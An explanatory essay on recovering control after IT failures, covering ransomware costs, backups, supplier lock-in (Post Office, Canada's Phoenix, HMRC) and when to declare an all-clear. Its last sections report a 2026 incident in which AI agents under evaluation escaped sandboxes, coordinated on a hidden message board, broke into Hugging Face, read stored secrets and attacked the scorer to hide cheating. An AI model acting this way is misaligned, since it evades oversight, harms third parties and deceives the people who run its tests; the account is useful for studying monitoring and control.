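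The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The modelled figure includes the cost of rebuilding the company's IT and of interrupted business at the company and its suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. The Centre made its estimate before the recovery was complete, and warned that the cost could rise if the attack had seriously affected factory equipment.

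According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the company would bear more than half the cost. That leaves less than £950 million for everyone else, an average of at most about £190,000 across 5,000 organisations. The losses were certainly uneven, because a firm that makes seats for one car factory loses nearly all its income when the factory stops, while a nearby café loses a few customers.

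An outage that is tolerable for one company may not be tolerable for its suppliers. A large carmaker may be able to survive five weeks without production, but a supplier with three weeks' cash cannot. Checking every machine before restarting is sound practice, but each extra day of checking costs other people money. A company could prepare by arranging emergency payments to its most exposed suppliers, which would also reduce the pressure on its engineers to reconnect machines too soon.

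### Are backups the answer?

All of these organisations had some backups, and their difficulties came from what those backups lacked. Security advisers routinely recommend backups. After the attack on Ireland, CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, passed on this advice in its *Conti Ransomware Analyst Note*, which recommends regularly backing up important data to an offline storage device. The advice is good, and having fewer backups would not have helped any of these organisations.

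| Organisation | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's HSE | Online backups and some tapes | Recent offline copies, and a quick way to restore thousands of systems |
| Maersk | Recent copies of most servers | A planned copy of the login directory, and a safe copy of the backup index |
| Colonial Pipeline | Backups that proved usable | Knowledge on the first day that they would work |

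The age of the copies matters more than the standard advice suggests. In Ireland, restoring a backup from the night before the attack would have lost only a day's work, but the intruder had already been on the HSE's servers for a week. A backup from before 7 May would have predated the intrusion into the servers, but a week of records would have been lost. To be sure of avoiding the intruder entirely, the HSE would have needed a copy from before 18 March and would have lost eight weeks of records. Many organisations would have to go back further. The Comptroller and Auditor General cites IBM research in which organisations took an average of 207 days to discover a breach. A hospital can't run on seven-month-old records, so an organisation needs recent data, older clean copies of its programs and settings, and a way to combine them.

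The copies also have to date from the same moment. If engineers restore the patient register to Monday and the laboratory system to Wednesday, some test results will belong to patients who aren't in the register. PwC therefore recommends testing whether an organisation can restore all its systems to the same moment, which is much harder than checking that one file opens.

Even with perfect backups, recovery can take too long. Suppose an organisation has offline backups of all its 1,000 servers, and its engineers need two days to restore the directory and can then restore 20 servers a day, so the whole job takes 52 days. A laboratory that can manage for three days without its system, or six if its staff do half the work by hand, needs its servers to be among the 80 restored in the first four days after the directory is back. If several other urgent services need those same four days, the organisation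 has to restore faster, find ways to do more of the work by hand, or decide in advance which service will go without.

More engineers would help only if they had instructions that a stranger could follow. The HSE had outside help within hours but still depended on a few people who knew how its systems fitted together. An organisation can test for the same weakness by giving an outside team its backups, written procedures and some empty machines, and asking them to rebuild one important service without phoning anybody who normally runs it.

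## Taking a system back from a supplier, or going back to the old one

An organisation that outsourced a system years ago would probably fail that test, because the people who normally run the system work for the supplier. It may only find this out when it tries to leave the supplier. An organisation that replaces an old system with a bad new one can get stuck in much the same way. Both need people or knowledge that they gave up earlier, often to save money.

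### How control passes to a supplier

Most organisations hand over control of a system without deciding to. They sign a contract for a service, and over the years the supplier acquires everything needed to run it. The supplier's programmers write the code and choose a data format that other software may not be able to read. Its engineers learn which faults matter and which odd settings they must never change, and they write down only some of this. Meanwhile the customer's technicians gradually leave, some of them to join the supplier.

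Economists call it lock-in when a customer stays with a supplier, even an unsatisfactory one, because leaving would cost too much. The usual protection is an exit plan, which sets out who would take over the service, how the data and knowledge would reach them, how long the move would take and what help the outgoing supplier must give.

Short contract extensions make lock-in worse. Suppose leaving a supplier costs £60 million and then saves £15 million a year, so it pays for itself in four years. A manager deciding only about next year compares a £60 million bill with a £15 million saving, and extends the contract. After eight one-year extensions, the organisation has missed out on £120 million of savings and still faces the original bill, which has probably grown because the supplier has added to the software and fewer people remember how its older parts work.

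### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office has been trying to leave the technology company Fujitsu for about a decade. Their agreement dates from July 1999 and covers Horizon, the system that records each branch's sales and cash. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* recounts how Horizon falsely showed money missing and how, between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who run the branches, of stealing it. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for the detailed records that could have shown whether a shortfall was real.

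In the mid-2010s the Post Office hired IBM to replace its branch software, Horizon, but gave up in 2016 and stayed with Fujitsu. It later abandoned a plan to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud service. It then tried to build a replacement itself, called New Branch IT (NBIT). This would have freed it from relying on any one supplier, but after two decades of outsourcing it had little experience of building such a system. According to project papers that became public in 2024, the cost had risen from an original £180 million to £1.1 billion, and the completion date had slipped by up to five years.

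The Post Office dropped the in-house plan in favour of outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. The new programme is worth about £410 million before tax.

Each time a replacement failed, the Post Office needed Fujitsu for longer. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* extended the contract to 31 March 2026. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Post Office disclosed that another one-year extension takes it to 31 March 2027 and costs £41 million before tax. According to the official notice of that extension, the Post Office may need six to twelve months more, depending on the new supplier's plans.

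None of these extensions was foolish in itself, because branches could not trade normally without Horizon and no other system was ready. The Post Office's mistake was failing to change that before the next deadline.

The Post Office's bargaining position had also been weak for years. In 2021, 22 years after signing the contract, it was still arranging the basic terms of its exit. A change to the contract that year added a process for giving it access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, along with Fujitsu's help in an orderly transfer to another supplier. A customer can get such terms much more cheaply before it signs, while several suppliers are competing for the work.

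### Changing the operator first

The Post Office's current plan separates two jobs that its earlier attempts combined. One supplier takes over the existing Horizon system from Fujitsu, while others help build its replacement. If the replacement is late again, the Post Office should at least no longer depend on Fujitsu.

In July 2025, the Post Office began looking for a company to take over Horizon (Post Office, 2025). The tender describes a "walk in and take over" arrangement, in which the new supplier accepts the system as it stands. The supplier must maintain the equipment in the data centre, manage the custom-built software, stabilise the service and move it to the cloud where necessary. The Post Office estimated the value of this work at £269 million before tax, for an initial five years and possibly two more. That is £54 million a year if the estimate covers only the first five years,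 or £38 million if it covers all seven. Fujitsu charges £41 million a year, so changing the operator will not save much money soon in either case, although the new supplier also has more to do.

Accenture, a consulting and technology company, won the contract in 2026. Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* says that Fujitsu will transfer "the knowledge, ways of working and key people" to Accenture. Accenture needs more than the code, because a new team could spend months finding out why the old one wrote it as it did. But relying on people is also a weakness, because engineers can refuse to move, and a few resignations at the wrong moment could remove knowledge that nobody has written down.

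Fujitsu is still supporting Horizon at the end of 2026. When the Post Office announced the Accenture contract, it said Fujitsu would stay until the parties had agreed a formal exit timeline. The Post Office has also hired OneView Commerce to supply the new till software and Escher to supply a component for setting up individual transactions. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office promises a phased introduction but gives no date for switching Horizon off. So far it has failed to take the system back from Fujitsu, and even a prompt exit in 2027 would come long after the worst harm.

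Leaving one supplier can also mean depending on another. In a separate notice, the Post Office justified giving Accenture a contract for other services connected to Horizon without competition. It argued that only Accenture could do the preparatory work while safely keeping those services running, partly because their login, network, security and monitoring systems were closely linked. The contract lasts only until the Post Office can hold a competition, but the same reasoning kept Fujitsu in place.

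### Canada's new pay system

In 2016, Canada's federal government replaced its pay system, which its own staff ran, with one called Phoenix. Phoenix paid tens of thousands of people wrongly, but the government could not go back to the old system, even though no supplier had taken over its payroll.

The government had good reasons to replace the old system, which was 40 years old and relied on specialists who were close to retirement. Employees had also complained about delays. The system had to pay about 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, under more than 80,000 pay rules. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department in charge, hired IBM to adapt a commercial product to these rules.

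PSPC also reorganised the pay advisers, who enter promotions, overtime and leave, and correct mistakes. The government eliminated about 1,200 adviser jobs in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new centre in Miramichi, a small city in New Brunswick. It expected to save C$70 million a year, mostly from needing fewer advisers. Few of the existing advisers agreed to move, so the centre had to hire many beginners.

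The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) shows that the staffing plan overestimated how many files each adviser could handle. Before the reorganisation, advisers handled an average of 184 employees' files each. PSPC expected 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 it knew that advisers there were managing only about 150. The centre already had 92,000 files but could handle only 69,000, yet PSPC then transferred another 92,000. At 150 files each, handling all these files would have taken more than 1,200 advisers, roughly the number of jobs the government had just cut.

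Phoenix was also unfinished. In 2012 IBM estimated that building and launching it would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including back pay, and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two. In June 2015 they also cancelled a trial in one department, because serious defects meant they could not hold it without delaying the launch.

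IBM told the government in mid-2015 that it might not meet the planned dates, and proposed launching nine months later. According to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018), an IBM executive testified that officials insisted on launching by April 2016 because the advisers had already received notice. IBM has an interest in blaming its customer, but the auditors found that the department's representatives gave senior officials a similar reason in January 2016, saying there were not enough advisers or money to keep the old system running during a delay.

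Fourteen departments and agencies had raised serious concerns just before that meeting. On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner, which the Treasury Board Secretariat had hired, recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple. It also advised running the old system alongside Phoenix in case something went wrong. The Phoenix executives did not consider this advice before the launch. On 18 February they told their deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, that everything was ready.

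The first 34 departments and agencies moved to Phoenix on 24 February 2016, and the other 67 followed on 21 April. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) estimates that 30 per cent of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and 51 per cent a year later. In the 46 departments that used Miramichi, the number of employees with outstanding pay requests rose from about 36,000 before the launch to more than 150,000 by June 2017. By then the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, and 59,000 others owed it C$295 million.

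Some people went without pay for months. Phoenix also generated one paycheque for C$3.5 million, though staff stopped it before it went out.

Statistics Canada had kept its own advisers, and about 20 per cent of its employees had pay problems. The prison service had laid its advisers off, and Phoenix paid more than two-thirds of its employees wrongly. The comparison is not a fair test of the advisers' value, because prison officers work shifts and earn allowances that Phoenix handled badly. But Statistics Canada also had complicated pay, with 11 collective agreements, and its managers credited the advisers' detailed knowledge for the better result.

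### When going back stopped being possible

Ministers later said they had never had a choice. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible in 2018, told senators that there "quite frankly was not an existing system to stay with", because the people who ran it had gone. Her predecessor, Judy Foote, testified that officials had told her "there was no going back", partly because they had let advisers go or moved them to other jobs (openparliament.ca).

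But the old system was still running when Phoenix started, and it paid the staff of the other 67 departments and agencies until April 2016. Jean Goulet, who led the audits, told the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance that going back to it might have been possible for a while, though the auditors had not checked.

| Date | What happened | Effect on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 to early 2016 | The government cuts about 1,200 adviser jobs in 46 departments | Most of the people who knew those departments' pay leave |
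| June 2015 | Executives cancel the trial | PSPC loses its chance to find faults while the old system still pays everyone |
| 24 February 2016 | 34 departments and agencies move to Phoenix | The old system still pays staff at the other 67 |
| 21 April 2016 | The other 67 move | The old system no longer pays anyone |
| About June 2016 | PSPC recognises that the problems are serious | No working system is left to return to |

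The 46 departments that used the Miramichi centre could no longer fully return to the old system even before Phoenix issued its first payment. The old software still worked, but the centre could handle only about three-eighths of their files with it. The other 55 departments and agencies had kept about 800 advisers between them, so they probably could have gone back to the old system, or stayed on it, until 21 April. After that, returning would have meant restarting the old system and updating its records with everything that had happened since.

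PSPC could have stopped the second stage, but it was watching for the wrong kind of failure. Marie Lemay, who became deputy minister after the launch, told a parliamentary committee that the main fear had been that data would not transfer between the systems and regular paycheques would not go out. The data transferred without a fatal error, so the second stage went ahead "by default". Nobody had made a contingency plan for advisers who could not keep up with the changes to people's pay (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #138 for Government Operations and Estimates*).

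The written contingency plan had the same gap. PSPC finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. It mostly covered a complete breakdown of Phoenix, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix was to keep running while staff solved the problem. A system that runs but produces wrong results is harder to plan for, because there is no obvious moment to give up on it. PSPC could have set one in advance, for example by deciding to postpone the second stage if more than 5 per cent of paycheques contained errors (the actual figure two weeks before that stage was 30 per cent).

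The decision to shorten the gap between the stages may have done more damage than any other. PSPC recognised that it had a serious problem about four months after the first stage. Under the original plan, the second stage would have come seven months after the first, in late September, so two-thirds of the departments and agencies would still have been on the old system when PSPC recognised the problem. With fewer departments on Phoenix, the problem might have taken longer to become obvious, but PSPC would have had several more months to notice it before the second stage.

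In another hearing on openparliament.ca, an MP explained how this happened. PSPC ran the new software and the new pay centre as two projects with independent timetables, so nobody had to ask whether cutting the advisers would make the old system useless as a backup before the new one had worked. This fits the rest of the evidence, since the staff cuts were on their own schedule and that made it harder to delay the software.

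Keeping a new system after a bad launch is sometimes better than going back to the old one. Queensland, in Australia, kept its pay system for health workers after a failure very similar to Canada's. According to an MP's summary of their testimony, Queensland officials began tackling the problem after the third pay run, brought in large numbers of extra staff and reached a steady state after four months. Canada's auditor general, Michael Ferguson, agreed that Queensland had recognised its problem much faster than Canada had. Extra advisers could have helped Canada too, but training them takes many months, and Canada had just let its trained advisers go.

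### Leaving Phoenix

By 2018 the Senate committee expected about C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending, equal to 31 years of the promised savings. PSPC had by then almost tripled its pay staff from 550 at launch. Global News' *Senate pulls out of Phoenix pay system citing unnecessary delays and errors* reports that the Senate itself decided to leave Phoenix. The Senate is a small employer, though, and can find another payroll service much more easily than a government with hundreds of thousands of staff.

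Phoenix's errors made it harder to replace. Ferguson told MPs that the government could not start a new system with hundreds of thousands of mistakes in its records, so it had to stabilise Phoenix whether or not it meant to keep it. That work is still unfinished. On 30 September 2025 the Miramichi centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, down from a recent peak of about 447,000. The backlog affected more than 133,000 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions were over a year old.

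Phoenix's replacement is Dayforce, a commercial product. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* acknowledges that Phoenix had "no viable path to revert" if it failed. This time the department plans a pilot with three organisations in 2027, followed by a gradual rollout. It will compare the two systems' pay calculations over several pay periods before each move, and it is designing a way to return to the old systems. It has also set points at which managers must decide whether to go ahead, using readiness measures agreed in advance.

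These plans address most of the criticisms of Phoenix, but a safe changeover is expensive. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* gives a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs of moving departments to the new system. The auditors thought the government was managing the project well enough to deliver accurate pay. However, the government had been slow to simplify the pay rules, so PSPC was adding custom features to Dayforce, as it had with Phoenix.

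In January 2026 PSPC also shortened the rollout, which was due to finish in 2034, by about three years. One reason was that running two pay systems at once is expensive and difficult. But running both is what allows PSPC to return to the old system, so it is again giving up some of its protection to save time and money. The new schedule is still far more cautious than two stages in two months, though PSPC acknowledges that shortening it adds risk.

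Two unions have other worries. PIPSC's *Leadership change at critical moment for Phoenix pay system* notes that the executive in charge of replacing Phoenix left two days after the auditors' report. PSAC's *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix* objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publishing the system's costs. Without those figures, outsiders would find it harder to judge whether another delay was worthwhile.

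### How the UK tax authority left Aspire

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects British taxes, did better at leaving a large technology contract. It had outsourced most of its computing since the 1990s, from 2004 through Aspire, a contract led by the French company Capgemini, with Fujitsu as a major subcontractor. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in 2014 that Aspire had cost £7.9 billion in just under ten years. The tax systems had been reliable, but HMRC had paid a high price for them and had lost much of the expertise it needed to manage without the contract.

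HMRC's contract with Capgemini was due to end in June 2017, and auditors were concerned that HMRC had made too little progress in planning what would follow. Switching everything over on that date would have put the collection of hundreds of billions of pounds at risk. HMRC instead agreed with Capgemini to break up the contract in stages, beginning in 2015.

HMRC first concentrated on regaining the ability to manage its own technology. Under Aspire, Capgemini had coordinated the other suppliers, so HMRC depended on one company for much of what it knew about its own computing. HMRC began to do more of the coordination itself and to deal directly with firms that had been subcontractors. It also set up its own company, Revenue and Customs Digital Technology Services, to employ technical staff. Those who transferred from the suppliers brought some of the undocumented knowledge with them.

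HMRC took back only part of the work. Capgemini still supported many of the tax applications and Fujitsu still ran data centres, under separate agreements. Moving old systems out of those data centres took years more. HMRC regained the power to decide who did each part of the work before it could do much of the work itself. That was enough for it to replace suppliers one at a time, and the tax systems kept running.

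HMRC had some advantages over the Post Office. It was a much larger customer, and its systems broadly worked, so it could change who ran them without replacing them at the same time. The Post Office has now taken a similar approach with Accenture, separating the two changes. Canada changed its software and most of its pay staff together, which left few people who could tell whether an error came from Phoenix or from a beginner's mistake.

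### What exit rules ask of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy for that service.

The firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its legal obligations or harming its service to customers. It must identify alternatives and write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, then test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. It must also let the firm recover its data in an easily accessible format, including when the supplier becomes insolvent. Before signing, the firm must consider whether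 it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies too heavily on that supplier.

The Post Office would have benefited from such terms in 1999. But a supplier that has gone bankrupt or lost its key engineers may be unable to help, even if its contract requires it to. A transition period also doesn't help when a system fails suddenly. Customers suffer within hours if payments stop, while moving a bank's main system to another supplier can take years. The bank needs another way to keep essential payments going in the meantime.

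These plans are also hard to test. A bank can check in an afternoon that it can export its data and that another program can read it, but rehearsing a complete move takes most of the work of moving. Many firms will therefore only talk through their plans in a meeting, and may miss as much as Rogers did in its drills.

### Is the ability to leave worth paying for?

Many companies object that being fully able to leave a supplier at short notice costs more than it saves. A firm may need a second supplier, a second copy of its software and staff who know both. It may also have to avoid its main supplier's most useful features because no competitor offers them.

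The objection is often correct. Suppose a bank expects to have to leave a supplier in a hurry once in 40 years. Leaving would cost €200 million without preparation, or €40 million with a second supplier on permanent standby. The standby saves €160 million every 40 years, or €4 million a year on average, so it is a bad investment if it costs €10 million a year. Now suppose a tested plan, regular data exports and a few trained staff cost €1 million a year and reduce the cost of leaving to €120 million. They save an average of €2 million a year, twice what they cost.

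These invented figures leave out the harm to people who cannot pay their rent while the bank is moving. The bank doesn't bear most of that harm, so regulators have a reason to require more preparation than it would choose. The calculation also assumes that no other bank is leaving the supplier at the same time. If a supplier to 50 banks fails, all 50 will want the same few alternatives, and a plan that looked adequate for each bank may work only for the first one to ask.

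The objection is much weaker during a changeover. A new system is far more likely to fail in its first months than in an average year, and the old system and its staff are already there. Keeping them still costs money, and entering the same changes in two pay systems would have been hard for Miramichi's overloaded advisers. But suppose keeping the old system and the advisers for one more year had cost Canada C$100 million (C$70 million in lost savings and a guess of C$30 million for everything else). If that had avoided even half of the C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending, it would have been worth doing at any chance of failure above one in eleven. The signs of trouble PSPC had pointed to a much higher chance than that. The Auditor General of Canada checked 81 of the functions Phoenix had at its launch and found that a fifth had failed their tests and nobody had retested them.

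## Checking that control has really returned

After restoring a system, an organisation has to decide whether the trouble is over. The people who decide know only about the faults they have found. Fixing those can stop the alarms while the cause or the intruder is still there, and by then everyone who has been waiting for the system wants to get back to work.

A repair can destroy evidence too. When engineers rebuild a server, they wipe the intruder's programs and any traces that might have led to the next infected machine. A repair that fixes only half the problem looks like a success, unlike Knight's bad repair, so anyone who then wants to keep the system off has no evidence to support their case.

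A quiet period is weaker evidence than it seems that an intruder has gone. Suppose responders think there is an even chance that an intruder remains, and that a remaining intruder would set off an alarm on one day in ten. After one quiet day, the chance that the intruder is still there has only fallen from 50 per cent to 47. It is 32 per cent after a week and 4 per cent after a month. If the alarms don't cover the place where the intruder is hiding, the chance stays at 50 per cent however long they wait.

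### The State Department's email

In November 2014 the US State Department found intruders in its unclassified email system and shut the system down for several days. At a public discussion in 2017, Richard Ledgett, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave some details of the fight to remove them. Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) quotes him as calling it "hand-to-hand combat within a network". He said intruders normally left once discovered, but these stayed and fought back.

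Ledgett did not name the department that was attacked or the country behind the attack, and he gave the wrong year. According to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017), the Washington Post corrected the year and linked his story to the State Department. The NSA confirmed the mistake but would not discuss the rest. Other current and former officials told the Post that the intruders were Russian. In the Post's account, which Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat* reproduces, the fight lasted 24 hours, and whenever the NSA cut the link between the malicious software and the server controlling it, the intruders set up a new one.

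Schneier on Security's *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"* quotes Ledgett as saying that the NSA could spy on the attackers' tools and tactics. This gave the defenders a great advantage, because the NSA could learn things about the attackers that the department's own computers did not show.

The State Department's email came back, but intruders apparently remained in its network. HSToday's *Months Later, Hackers Still Inside State Department’s Network* cites a February 2015 Wall Street Journal report based on three people familiar with the investigation. According to that report, government staff, contractors and the NSA still saw signs of the intruders after repeatedly scanning the network and taking some systems offline. The Register's *Hellooo, NSA?* (2015) says that Bloomberg's sources also described the attack as continuing.

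These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials. They are consistent only if the 24-hour fight missed some of the intruders or the intruders got back in afterwards. Either way, the department's staff were using their email again for months before anyone could be confident about who else was on the network.

### OpenAI's first repair

In July 2026 OpenAI resumed work too early after a security incident that its own AI models had caused. The incident happened during a test of how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that it could measure their full ability. The agents bypassed this isolation and broke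 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the first warning signs | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 32 |
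| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online | 1 |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 1 |
| 8 July | The agents regain internet access | 1 |
| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | 3 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing its source | 3 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | 3 |
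| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 1 |

In late May the team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents in separate tests help each other. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they should not have been able to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

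The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a second chance to intervene. Responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. A test of hacking ability is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have found the alert easy to dismiss.

On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service that supplied them with software. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had found. A rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident. This was fast and competent work as a repair to a broken service.

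But the tests resumed with the same kind of agents and the same tasks. These included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents tended to take bigger risks when they were stuck. The model that later led the attack had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI found afterwards that this training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages but did not change what the model had learned.

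The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Restarting the tests had amounted to declaring that control was restored, so this was a failed attempt to regain it. Ireland's health service would have had a similar problem if it had restored a backup made after the intruder got in. Repairing a server doesn't remove behaviour that an AI model learned in training, so a clean restore may mean going back to a version from before that training.

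### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the weaknesses the attacker used, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing its passwords and keys. It had also hired outside investigators and told the police. It did not say the incident was over, and it was still finding out whether the attack had affected customers' data.

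On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack, and they were still running. Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Removing an intruder's account is not enough if another intruder can use what remains to create a new one.

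The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

### What OpenAI stopped and changed

This time OpenAI stopped far more. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, took the software service out of that environment and started rebuilding the compromised machines.

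By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the family of models behind the attack was off. They had also locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another saved version from the same family and shut that down too. Staff may have missed this version because it had little traffic. A company can't be sure it has switched off every copy of a model unless it has a complete list of the copies.

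Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused part of the training of models meant for release for two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold, and many research projects had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI acted partly because of the incident and partly because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause.

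In June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the alert on 19 July, and had taken another half-hour to reach the right people, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, about an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

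OpenAI now also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the monitors may work less well on a different one.

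Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. According to the Times, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

### A security failure or a loss of control?

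Much of this looks like an ordinary security failure. One team's observations did not reach another, on-call staff let suspicious activity continue, and the monitors OpenAI used elsewhere were not running on these tests. Investigators of break-ins by humans often find similar mistakes, as they did in Ireland. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that a model able to do all this "was not fully contained in a sandbox" and called the episode a control failure.

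But no human had told the agents to attack anyone. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide the cheating from it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

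The companies' own views have changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later as the result of models using strategies it had not intended. Anthropic, another AI developer, discovered three earlier break-ins by its own models only by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It first thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later blamed both poor operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions.

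OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so the incident was not a loss of control in the drastic sense that the International AI Safety Report uses. The State Department had no such power over its intruders. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have this shutdown power. OpenAI already had it, but did not know for eleven days that it needed to use it.

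The two readings call for different repairs. If the fault was only in the sandbox, engineers can fix the sandbox and resume. If it was also in the models, the same models may find another way out of the repaired sandbox, as happened on 8 July. That second escape favours the second reading, though the setting also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A hundredfold drop from 700 agents would still leave seven. This estimate is crude because the agents drew each other in and a smaller group might never have formed, but it is a reason to repair the models as well as the sandbox.

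### What should come before an all-clear

Before restarting a system, responders should have an explanation of the failure that they can test. They can reproduce the failure in an isolated copy of the system, apply the repair and check that the failure stops. On 6 July OpenAI could explain how the agents had taken over the service, but not why agents from separate tests were cooperating on work that nobody had given them. Unexplained behaviour like this is a reason to delay the restart. When a model may be the cause, the trial also has to include the model and the tasks that triggered the failure, because scanning the servers won't show how the model will behave.

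Responders should then look for effects elsewhere and at earlier dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Its investigators eventually traced the first unexpected file to 20 April, five weeks before anyone noticed a problem.

Such a search needs good records and a fast way to read them. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own computers. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

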